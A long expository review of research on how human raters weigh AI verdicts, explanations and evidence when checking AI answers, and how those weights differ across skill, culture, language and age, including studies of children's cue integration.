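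Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Some raters could double their hourly pay by being right at least 80% of the time. Among raters without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from 61% to 67%. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than those without help.

### Practice and the 91.3% figure

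In a follow-up, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, so they could use majority votes. The majority votes were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining them with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

Practice may explain much of this improvement. The follow-up was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In a later round, raters from the same pool who had no help were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%, and evidence raised this only to 90.5%. The full display with the confidence level now significantly reduced raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences, to 70.0%.

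The best display therefore depends on the raters' skill. An assistant tested only on beginners could make experienced raters worse.

### When raters think the AI knows more

The workers who checked facts for DeepMind could often judge a sentence for themselves, but *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) studied questions that people knew little about. It began by reanalysing a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a chatbot answered hard questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. The result seemed to show that people could question an AI and catch its mistakes.

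Based on the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the factual questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy. On questions about long stories, which people didn't have time to read in full, the number of messages made no clear difference.

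A person who copies a chatbot's answers without checking them can still be more accurate than either would be alone. Suppose a chatbot is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, and the person knows 30% of the answers. If the person answers those questions and copies the chatbot on the rest, their accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. The advantage disappears if the chatbot is right on every question the person can answer.

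Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that only 55% of people's first answers were right. After they talked to the AI, the probability they gave to its original answer rose from 53% to 81%, according to a fitted model, which is slightly more than its accuracy justified. In the experiments on advice, by contrast, people usually gave an adviser less than half the weight, but people who know almost nothing about a question have little reason to doubt the AI's answer.

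The main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers estimated the probability of each answer, read a long answer from GPT-4 and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. The researchers told participants the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its accuracy was 75%. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

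The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and neither group beat the AI. When the AI's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People's confidence in the AI's answer rose after they read it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their comments show that when they found nothing that contradicted the answer, many took that as support for it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

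Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits an existing belief. But unbiased researchers could also become more confident in wrong answers. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. When a search finds no contradiction, the probability that the answer is right rises from 75% to 83%, so an unbiased researcher should become more confident in it, even though some of these answers are wrong.

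A better test would check whether people who never saw the AI's answers did better on the 12 questions it got wrong. The researchers recruited ten people who used only web searches. Their overall accuracy was 73%, about the same as for people who saw the AI's answers, and two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. This suggests that some people could find the right answers without the AI, but ten people are too few to show whether seeing its answers made the main participants less accurate.

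### Arguments for both answers

If raters give too much weight to one persuasive answer, showing them an argument for each answer might correct this. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read an AI-written argument for each answer before they talked to the AI. This is a one-turn debate, in which each side argues once, with no replies.

People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's original answer. They moved by an average of 1.07 in log odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. At those averages, someone who started at 50% would end at 74% rather than 83%. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read the arguments were also more accurate when the AI's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but still no better than the AI's 75%. The arguments seem to have made people more cautious about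 the AI in general, since people who read them were not significantly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

At DeepMind, raters who saw two opposed arguments didn't rely too much on the AI, but they also gained nothing from it. Averaging would predict something like this. Suppose a rater would score a sentence at 70 without help, and the two arguments have scale values of 20 and 80. If all three values have equal weight, the rater's judgment falls to (20 + 80 + 70) / 3 = 56.7.

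Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may instead have ignored the arguments. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. These results are therefore weak evidence about longer debates between AIs trained to debate. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which debates helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

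### Explanations and missed errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help for people checking answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The answers ranged from where a study took place to its main finding. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an AI-written explanation.

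| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different mistakes. With an AI explanation, people rejected almost no right answers but missed more than half of the wrong ones.

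The explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, from 4.1 with the full article to 5.4 on a 1-to-7 scale. People trusted the explanations themselves no more than the article or the paragraphs. They may have seen the explanation as a second opinion that confirmed the answer.

The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. In fact, they had asked the AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an AI that they think is checking answers when it has been told to defend them. An AI asked to check the answers would have missed fewer errors, and people would probably have caught more.

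For simple facts such as a location, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy, but for lists and summaries, people were less accurate with the AI explanation than with the full article. A reader can check a place name against one sentence, but may have to read a whole article to notice that a summary is wrong.

### Which parts people say they use

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each judged eight AI verdicts on factual claims. They could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Everyone saw the verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

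After each decision, participants ticked the information they had based it on. They ticked the evidence 67.8% of the time, the explanation 51.8%, the verdict 41.1%, the certainty 31.0% and their own knowledge 20.3%. These percentages don't measure how much weight participants gave each item, since someone could tick the evidence after barely glancing at it. Norman Anderson's warning about people's reports of which cues they used also applies here.

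How often people opened the documents is better evidence. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, perhaps because they didn't have to leave the page. The share was 83% in the group without a real explanation, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Some people seem to have relied on the explanation instead of opening every document.

This didn't make people more likely to accept wrong verdicts. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. Explanations may therefore do less harm when people can easily check them than when people have nothing else to rely on, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

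In the DeepMind study, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together still relied too much on the AI, so access to the evidence isn't always enough. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues. Everyone in that experiment saw a verdict, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one. Participants could also ask for more research, which is an easier way to resist a doubtful verdict than declaring it wrong.

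People also judged the evidence by superficial cues. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. Raters who are given raw evidence have to weigh it themselves, and they may do it badly.

### Replacing a judgment or outweighing it

A verdict could mislead a rater in two ways. The rater might stop reading the evidence and rely on the verdict instead, or might read the evidence but give the verdict too much weight. The following example uses illustrative numbers. A rater has an initial impression of 50 with a weight of 1. The quotes contradict the answer, with a value of 20 and a weight of 3, so the judgment without a verdict is

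(1 × 50 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 27.5.

The assistant wrongly calls the answer accurate, and the rater gives this verdict a value of 90 and a weight of 3. If the rater averages it with the quotes, the judgment rises to

(1 × 50 + 3 × 20 + 3 × 90) / 7 = 54.3.

If the rater doesn't read the quotes, it rises to 80. Either way, a rater who accepts answers above 50 now accepts a wrong one.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the quotes and the verdict independently. Suppose quotes that support the answer have a value of 80 and quotes that contradict it have a value of 20. With the same weights, switching from contradicting to supporting quotes raises the judgment by 45 points when there is no verdict, by 26 points if the rater averages the quotes with a verdict, and not at all if the verdict has replaced the quotes.

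The evidence is mixed on whether raters use AI help in place of their own checking. People opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, which suggests that it replaced some of their reading. But every form of help made DeepMind's raters slower, and showing the confidence level tended to slow them further, so they probably weren't just copying the verdict. Even a rater who reads everything may count the same evidence twice, because the assistant based its verdict on the quotes the rater is reading.

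### When hiding the verdict costs accuracy

Hiding an AI assistant's verdict deprives raters of help that is often right. When the DeepMind assistant was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only the evidence.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. The best policy it found was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people, along with the AI's full prediction. This contradicts the DeepMind result on what to show people in doubtful cases, but the practical disagreement is small because showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

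An AI's verdict can help more when people do poorly on their own. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined court rulings against defendants who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. The AI assistant was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

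Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit on questions where the AI had low confidence. People were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose 17.4 percentage points when the AI's top answer was right and did not rise significantly when it was wrong. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people who saw its suggestions did little better than if they had copied its answers.

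The DeepMind figures give a rough idea of when a verdict is worth showing. Raters who saw a verdict were about 7 points more accurate than those who saw only evidence when the AI was right, and about 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If raters always responded this way, the verdict would help once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than raters who saw its verdict, so showing raters the verdict and letting them decide would be best only between those two thresholds. Raters would probably do better on easier sentences, so the thresholds are only approximate.

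The results from Irons and colleagues give less reason to rule out AI explanations. The table below shows what accuracy would be if the share of errors people caught and the share of right answers they rejected did not depend on how many answers were wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
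| 30% | 86% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 69% | 50% |

When few answers are wrong, the AI explanation gives the highest accuracy, because people reject fewer good answers with it. But accuracy treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a good one as equally bad. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people with the explanation would accept about 60 of them and reject 17 good answers. With the full article, they would accept 26 wrong answers and reject 82 good ones. The article would therefore be better if accepting a wrong answer did more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good one.

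## Whether raters from different backgrounds use the same weights

Seeing an AI's evidence helped DeepMind's inexperienced raters more than its experienced ones. If skill, education or culture also changes how much weight people give each cue, the ratings an AI answer gets depend partly on which raters a company hires.

### Four ways raters can differ

Two people can score the same answer differently for four reasons. One of them may tend to give higher scores. One of them may use the scale differently, for example by keeping every score near the middle. They may perceive the same cue differently, or perceive it the same way but give it different weights.

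In the following illustration, each answer has strong or weak citations and passes or fails a fact check. A baseline rater assigns a value of 70 to strong citations and to a pass, and 30 to weak citations and to a failure. This rater averages the two cues with equal weights and has no initial impression. Each of the other four raters differs from the baseline in one respect.

| Rater | Average score | Effect of strong citations | Effect of a pass |
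|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Adds 10 points to every score | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Keeps scores near the middle | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Gives strong citations a value of only 50 | 45 | 10 | 20 |
| Weighs citations 25% and the check 75% | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Comparing average ratings can't show whether two groups use the same weights. The last rater has the same average score as the baseline rater despite using different weights, and the second rater has a different average despite using the same weights as the baseline.

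A better test is whether a cue's effect differs between groups, which statisticians call an interaction between group and cue. Even an interaction isn't conclusive. Citations have a smaller effect on three of these raters, but only one of the three has different weights. For that rater, the check has more influence by the same amount that citations have less.

A combination of differences can also produce this pattern. A rater who sees little difference between strong and weak citations, but spreads scores widely, could also show effects of 10 and 30. Removing the citations would distinguish this rater from the one with unequal weights. The effect of the check would rise from 30 to 40 for the rater with unequal weights, and from 30 to 60 for the one who spreads scores widely. Researchers therefore need to fit weights to each person's ratings and include some answers with a cue missing.

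### Differences in average ratings

Most research on raters' backgrounds compares average ratings. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight collections of safety ratings that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries with similar values into cultural zones, and a rater's zone helped to predict safety ratings in six of the eight.

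On average, the zones explained about 5% of the differences between raters, and demographic characteristics explained about as much, so most of the variation was between people with similar backgrounds. The statistical model adds a fixed amount for each zone, so it measures whether raters from a zone lean towards "safe" or "unsafe", not how they weigh the features of a text. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) similarly adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics to a baseline preference.

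Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items would get a culture-blind label of "safe" even though raters from at least one cultural group would consider them unsafe. Different weights could cause this, but so could a stricter safety threshold, which would change judgments only on borderline items.

Similar averages don't show that groups use the same weights either. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters chose between two actions in everyday situations. Support for actions that expressed a given trait was similar across nationalities and across genders, but the groups could still have had different reasons for their choices.

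One experiment found that groups differed both in how they rated chatbots overall and in how they responded to a particular signal. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) showed people conversations in which a chatbot either behaved like a companion, for example by validating the user's feelings, or did not. In the larger of two studies, 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria rated the chatbots. Ratings varied with education, income and political leaning whether or not the chatbot behaved like a companion, which suggests that some groups rate chatbots higher in general. Companionship behaviour lowered trust on average, and it put women off more than men. Women may have given the behaviour more weight, or they may have seen it as a worse sign.

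### How the mix of raters decides the label

The weights raters use can change which of two answers they prefer. For example, if answer 1 has good citations but does badly on a fact check, and answer 2 has poor citations but does well on the fact check, only raters who give more weight to citations would prefer answer 1.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the citations | 90 | 50 |
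| Value of the fact check | 40 | 80 |
| Score with weights of 0.7 for citations and 0.3 for the check | 75 | 59 |
| Score with weights of 0.3 for citations and 0.7 for the check | 55 | 71 |

For a rater who favours citations, answer 1 scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75. All the raters agree on every cue's value and use the same rule, but disagree about which answer is better.

If 60% of the raters favour citations, the average scores are 67 for answer 1 and 63.8 for answer 2, and a majority also prefers answer 1. If 40% favour citations, the averages are 63 and 66.2, and answer 2 wins. A company's labels could therefore reverse if it changed its recruitment agency and got a different mix of raters, even if no individual rater changed their mind.

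Chance also affects the label when few raters judge each pair. With three raters drawn at random from a large pool in which 60% favour citations, the majority would choose answer 1 only 65% of the time. Hiring more raters from the same pool would make the label more consistent, but if the fact check is the more valid cue, a large panel would choose the worse answer almost every time.

The answer with the higher average score can also lose the majority vote. Suppose the raters who favour the check give it a weight of 0.8, and so score answer 1 at 50 and answer 2 at 74. If they make up 45% of the pool, the majority still prefers answer 1, but answer 2 has the higher average, 65.8 to 63.8.

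A reward model trained on the 60–40 pool's choices would give answer 1 a lead of about 0.41 points. It would learn the same lead from raters who all considered the answers nearly equal and chose answer 1 slightly more often, so the choices alone don't show whether the raters disagree with each other or are each undecided.

Some raters may also need a larger difference between two answers before they choose one. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, which models how children judge which way a balance will tip, estimates both a weight and a threshold for each child. The same approach would work for raters who can call a tie. The scores in the table differ by 16 points, so a rater with a threshold of 20 would call a tie with either set of weights.

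### Weights in real preference data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) comes closest to measuring such weights in the data that companies use for training. It used a program to find recurring differences between paired answers, such as one being prose and the other a list, and a language model to describe them. It then estimated how much each difference affected raters' choices.

In the Community Alignment collection, many people had rated enough conversations for the researchers to estimate effects for each person. On average, people strongly preferred lists to prose, but the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred prose (the individual effects of prose had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42). People agreed more about direct, practical answers (mean 0.39, standard deviation 0.22). If those effects follow a bell curve, about 4% of raters would dislike such answers.

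The researchers also tested for differences between groups. In their model, the probability that a rater chooses the first answer is

σ(α + (β + δ)z + other terms),

where σ converts the total into a probability and z is how much more of a feature the first answer has than the second. The feature's general effect is β, and δ is the extra effect in the rater's group. If δ is zero for every group, they all respond to the feature in the same way. A general leaning towards high scores doesn't matter here, because it would raise both answers equally.

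The effect of prose differed by raters' education and gender. The effect of direct, practical answers differed by education, and the effect of advice to make cautious choices that respect authority differed by country. The effect of mentioning environmental sustainability differed by country and politics. For each of these groupings, at most five of the 31 features had significantly different effects.

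These results are good evidence that people respond differently to features of AI answers, but weaker evidence that groups do. The significance tests don't show how large the group differences are. The group model also has no term for individual raters, so a few people with unusual tastes and many ratings could make a whole group look different. The estimated effects combine value and weight, so if educated raters respond more favorably to prose, they might see it as a better sign or might care more about format.

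Accounting for individual differences also improved predictions only slightly. When the researchers gave each person their own coefficient for prose, based on up to 16 of that person's conversations, a standard measure of predictive accuracy rose by at most 1.1%. Individual coefficients for other features might improve predictions more. But nearly all the features concerned style and subject matter, so the study doesn't show whether groups differ in how they weigh stated confidence, citations or automated checks.

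Comparing whole collections of ratings can exaggerate the differences between raters. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, strongly preferred an informal tone, while raters in a collection called PRISM disliked it. But PRISM encouraged conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where an informal tone may be less suitable than in answers to casual questions.

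### The same rule with different weights

People who all average their cues can still give them different weights. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, for example, most participants' judgments fit simple averaging at some point, but they gave the bot's advice very different weights.

*Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* (Ortega, Murai and Whitney, 2025) found a similar mixture in how people read emotions. Students judged how a person in a film or home video felt. Some saw only the person, some saw only the background, and others saw both. The researchers then compared two models of how people combined the person and the background. One model always weights the two cues equally, while the other weights each cue by how clear it is, so a blank face counts for little when the background is a funeral.

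Equal weighting did better than weighting by clarity in the first experiment, with still images, and about as well in the second, with videos. Both experiments used group averages. In the third, 124 students judged the same videos under all three conditions, so the researchers could predict each student's final judgments from that student's judgments of the two cues. Weighting by clarity did better overall, although equal weighting fitted some students best. Models in which people switched between cues did worse than both.

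Both successful models are weighted averages, so the students seem to have used the same rule with different weights. But the evidence for individual strategies is weaker than it seems. The two models' predictions correlated with the students' judgments at 0.596 and 0.589, a small difference on which to sort people into types. The researchers also used the whole group to estimate how clear each cue was, so they didn't measure how clear it seemed to each student. And judging an emotion in a video is different from judging the quality of an AI answer.

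Raters of AI answers can also give the same score for different reasons. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed evaluators through three rounds of scoring chatbot answers. Even when their scores were unanimous, they gave different explanations. They shared a habit of rewarding answers for having many references, whether or not the references were credible. A company that checked only how often its raters agreed would have missed both the different reasons and the shared mistake.

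### Expert and lay readers

Experts and other people differ most clearly when they judge creative writing, which has no right answer. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) used 101 readers' ratings of 1,471 stories written by humans or AI. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes of mood, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. They compared how much each model relied on each feature.

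The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, responded to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, responded more to the development of themes, variety of style and the course of emotions through the story. But the experts and non-experts mostly came from different collections, with different stories and rating forms, which may explain some of the apparent effect of expertise.

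Marco and colleagues also found that a flexible model predicted preferences better than one that adds up weighted features. Readers may respond to combinations of features, which a single weight per feature can't describe. For example, long sentences may work in one story and not in another.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI passages. When the AI worked only from a prompt, the trained readers favoured the human writing by odds of nearly eight to one, while the other readers favoured the AI writing.

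*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar gap between experts and lay judges, which depended on the kind of AI. When the AI worked from a prompt, experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time and lay judges 44.0%. After developers had trained the AI further on high-quality books, experts preferred the AI's writing 62.2% of the time and lay judges 68.9%. A fixed preference for human writing can't explain the experts' change. They may have given more weight to some quality that only the further-trained AI's writing had. The judges' comments support this, since experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, while one lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. Researchers would need to vary such qualities separately to tell whether lay judges gave them less weight or didn't notice them.

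### Skill at the task and experience with AI

For code, unlike fiction, researchers can check whether the expert is right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

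| Python skill | People | Hidden mistakes found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Programming skill had a correlation of 0.34 with success at catching AI agents' mistakes (p = 0.041). People who often delegated work to agents were not significantly better at it, though a sample of 36 could easily miss a modest benefit. The figures for skill are also imprecise because they rest on few mistakes. Beginners caught about 2 of 12, and advanced programmers caught about 8 of 14.

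Better programmers could read the code more easily, so they may have had a better second cue rather than giving the passed check less weight. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling everyone in plain words what the code did wrong, then measuring how much a passed check still raised their confidence.

The same person's scrutiny also seemed to vary from task to task. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden mistake. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, which varied greatly. Weights measured just after a visible mistake may therefore differ from the ones a person normally uses.

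Knowing how chatbots work may help more than using them often. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and they could look up anything they liked. Those who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended very little on the answer and mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots.

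A rater who never opens sources will look in the data like one who gives them no weight, even though they might give a contradicting source a lot of weight if they read it. Training this rater to interpret sources better would achieve little, but showing the relevant passage beside the answer might change their verdict.

Not every study finds differences between people from different backgrounds. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found no demographic differences in how far 295 people used guidance when judging whether faces were real or computer-generated. The guidance was wrong half the time. The study measured use by how often people's answers matched the guidance, which also depends on how well people judge faces unaided. On average, people matched 30.3 of 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of 40 wrong ones,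 which the researchers took as a sign that people used the guidance strategically. But earlier participants without guidance were right about 67% of the time, so people who ignored it would have matched about 27 and 13. The guidance seems to have pulled people towards right and wrong answers about equally.

### Language, culture and the rule itself

The language of an answer can change how people respond to an AI's stated confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each saw the beginnings of AI answers to 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Because the same people judged answers in both languages, differences between people can't explain the results.

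People relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. They also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, where phrases like "I think" are more common and may signal less doubt. Rathi and colleagues conclude that people discount hedges more in Japanese. If so, the languages differ in how much doubt a hedge conveys. The results don't show that people give confidence less weight in Japanese, because the effect of confidence is the gap in reliance between strong and hedged answers, and reliance was higher for both.

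Cultures might differ in the rule people use to combine signals. *Prediction of Performance from Motivation and Ability* (Singh, 1980) reviewed experiments in which students predicted how well someone would perform. Americans seemed to multiply motivation by ability, while Indians seemed to average them. *An Integration-Theoretical Analysis of Cultural and Developmental Differences in Attribution of Performance* (Gupta and Singh, 1980) tested this further and again found averaging instead of the American pattern.

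The two rules imply different beliefs about effort. Suppose motivation rises from 40 to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. If people multiply ability by motivation and divide by 100, predicted performance rises from 20 to 40 for someone with an ability of 50, and from 40 to 80 for someone with an ability of 100. If they average the two with equal weights, it rises by 20 points for both people. Singh interprets this difference to mean that Americans expect effort to help able people more, while Indians expect it to help everyone equally.

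If some overseers multiplied cues in this way, good citations would barely raise their score for an answer that did very badly on a fact check, while overseers who average would still raise the score by the usual amount. No one seems to have compared the rules that people from different cultures use for AI answers, and a rule found on one task may not carry over to another. In *Cultural, Developmental, and Task Differences in Prediction of Performance*, Srivastava and Singh (1986) proposed that the rule depends on the task as well as on culture, and reported results that fitted this.

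People who follow the same rule could also seem to follow different ones if they use the rating scale differently. In the example, multiplying gives predictions of 20, 40 and 80. A student who spaced these evenly on the scale would produce parallel lines, just like someone who averages. Asking people to compare two hypothetical persons, as in Birnbaum's work on adjectives, could help show whether Americans and Indians combine motivation and ability differently or only use the scale differently.

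## Whether the weights change with age

Age could change the rule people use to combine signals, as culture may do when people predict performance from motivation and ability, or it could change only the weights. Psychologists have studied changes in the rule mainly in children and changes in the weights mainly in older adults, without using AI answers. The largest comparison of how age groups judge chatbots measured their preferences but not the weights they give to each signal.

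### Children and trait words

Adults who average conflicting signals might only be applying something they learned at school. A five-year-old doesn't know what an average is, so averaging at that age would suggest that it comes naturally. Hendrick, Franz and Hoving (1975), in *How do children form impressions of persons?*, tested this with 48 children, 12 from each of four school grades. The children heard words such as "kind" or "mean" and pointed to one of seven faces made of felt, from a deep frown (1) to a happy smile (7), to show how much they would like such a person.

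The experimenter then used each child's own ratings to make pairs. Most pairs combined a trait the child had rated 7 with one rated 5, or a trait rated 1 with one rated 3.

| Average age | Very good trait | Fairly good trait | Both | Very bad trait | Fairly bad trait | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 7.00 | 5.04 | 6.00 | 1.17 | 2.96 | 1.78 |
| 7.8 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.00 | 1.08 | 3.00 | 2.29 |
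| 10.1 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 6.30 | 1.00 | 3.17 | 1.75 |
| 11.0 | 6.92 | 5.00 | 6.21 | 1.42 | 3.29 | 2.00 |

Every age group liked someone with both good traits less than someone with only the very good one. If the children had been adding the values of the traits, they would have liked the person with both at least as much. The ratings of pairs were close to the midpoint between the two single-trait ratings, and only one of the eight pair ratings differed significantly from it.

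Part of this shift may come from how the experimenter chose the words. If a child rates a word at the end of the scale, the next rating can only stay there or move inwards. When half the children rated the single words again, their ratings of the very bad words moved inwards by about 0.28 points, even though no second trait had been added. That is almost half of the youngest group's shift for bad pairs, which was from 1.17 to 1.78. The youngest group's shift for good pairs was a full point, which is harder to explain this way.

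The children also rated two contradictory pairs, "good" with "bad" and "kind" with "terrible". They pointed to the neutral middle face in 70 of 96 cases. This fits both averaging and adding, since a good trait and an equally bad one cancel out under either rule. Some children may have chosen the middle face because they weren't sure.

### Chocolate bars and the adding rule

The best-known claim that the rule changes with age concerns the area of rectangles. According to *The effect of stimulus variability on children's judgements of quantity*, experiments by Anderson and Cuneo (1978) and Cuneo (1980) found that children aged three to five judged area by adding length and width, while older children multiplied them. A child who adds would think that a 4 × 16 cm chocolate bar is as big as an 8 × 12 cm one, because both pairs of sides add up to 20, even though the second bar is 50% larger.

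Anderson and Cuneo suggested that young children use one adding-type process for many kinds of judgment. The evidence for adding was that young children's ratings formed parallel lines on a graph instead of fanning out. Averaging can also produce parallel lines, so the claim is compatible with the results for trait words.

Gigerenzer and Richter (1990), in *Context Effects and Their Interaction with Development*, argued that the experiments were unlikely to find anything else. They calculated that if the children had been multiplying, three of the experiments had only a 9% chance of detecting it, and a fourth only 6%. Anderson and Cuneo had put the figure above 99%, partly because they pooled all four experiments. Young children's ratings are also noisy. When Gigerenzer and Richter had people rate the same rectangles twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.96 on average for adults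 but only 0.67 for children aged five and six.

So they dropped the rating scale. In the first of four experiments, they showed 40 children and 20 adults two wooden bars wrapped in silver paper and asked which had more chocolate. Everyone judged each of ten pairs six times, and adding and multiplying gave different answers for every pair.

| How people chose | Aged 5–6 | Aged 7–9 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
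| By true area | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| By true area, but favouring the square when areas were equal | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| By true area, but favouring the longer bar when areas were equal | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| By one side only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By height plus width | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No clear pattern | 5 | 3 | 1 |

No child fitted the adding rule. But when the youngest children rated rectangles on a scale, their average ratings formed roughly parallel lines, as in the earlier experiments. Only 7 of the 17 children who did this task showed that pattern individually, so the group average matched a rule that most of them didn't follow.

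This doesn't completely rule out adding. The test relies on children perceiving length accurately, so that 16 cm seems twice as long as 8 cm. If long sides seem shorter than they are, a child could add the two perceived lengths and still choose the bar with the larger area. If perceived length is logarithmic, adding the perceived lengths gives exactly the same choices as multiplying the actual ones.

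Other experiments suggest that the number of cues children use may change more than the rule. In *Judgments of quantity and conservation of quantity* (1989), 40 children did Anderson and Cuneo's task. Twenty of them had passed a test of whether they understood that an area stays the same when its shape changes. These children were eight years old on average and generally seemed to add height and width. The 20 who had failed the test were 6.7 on average and tended to go by only one side. But in *Area Judgment from Width and Height Information*, five-year-olds gave height and width the same weight when they saw them as two separate lines. Young children may find it easier to use both cues when each is shown separately.

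### Learning which signal to ignore

One clear change in weights with age is in perception. *The Development of Audio-Visual Integration for Temporal Judgements* describes an experiment in which people saw flashes and heard beeps, and reported the number of one or the other. They should have given no weight to the signal they weren't reporting.

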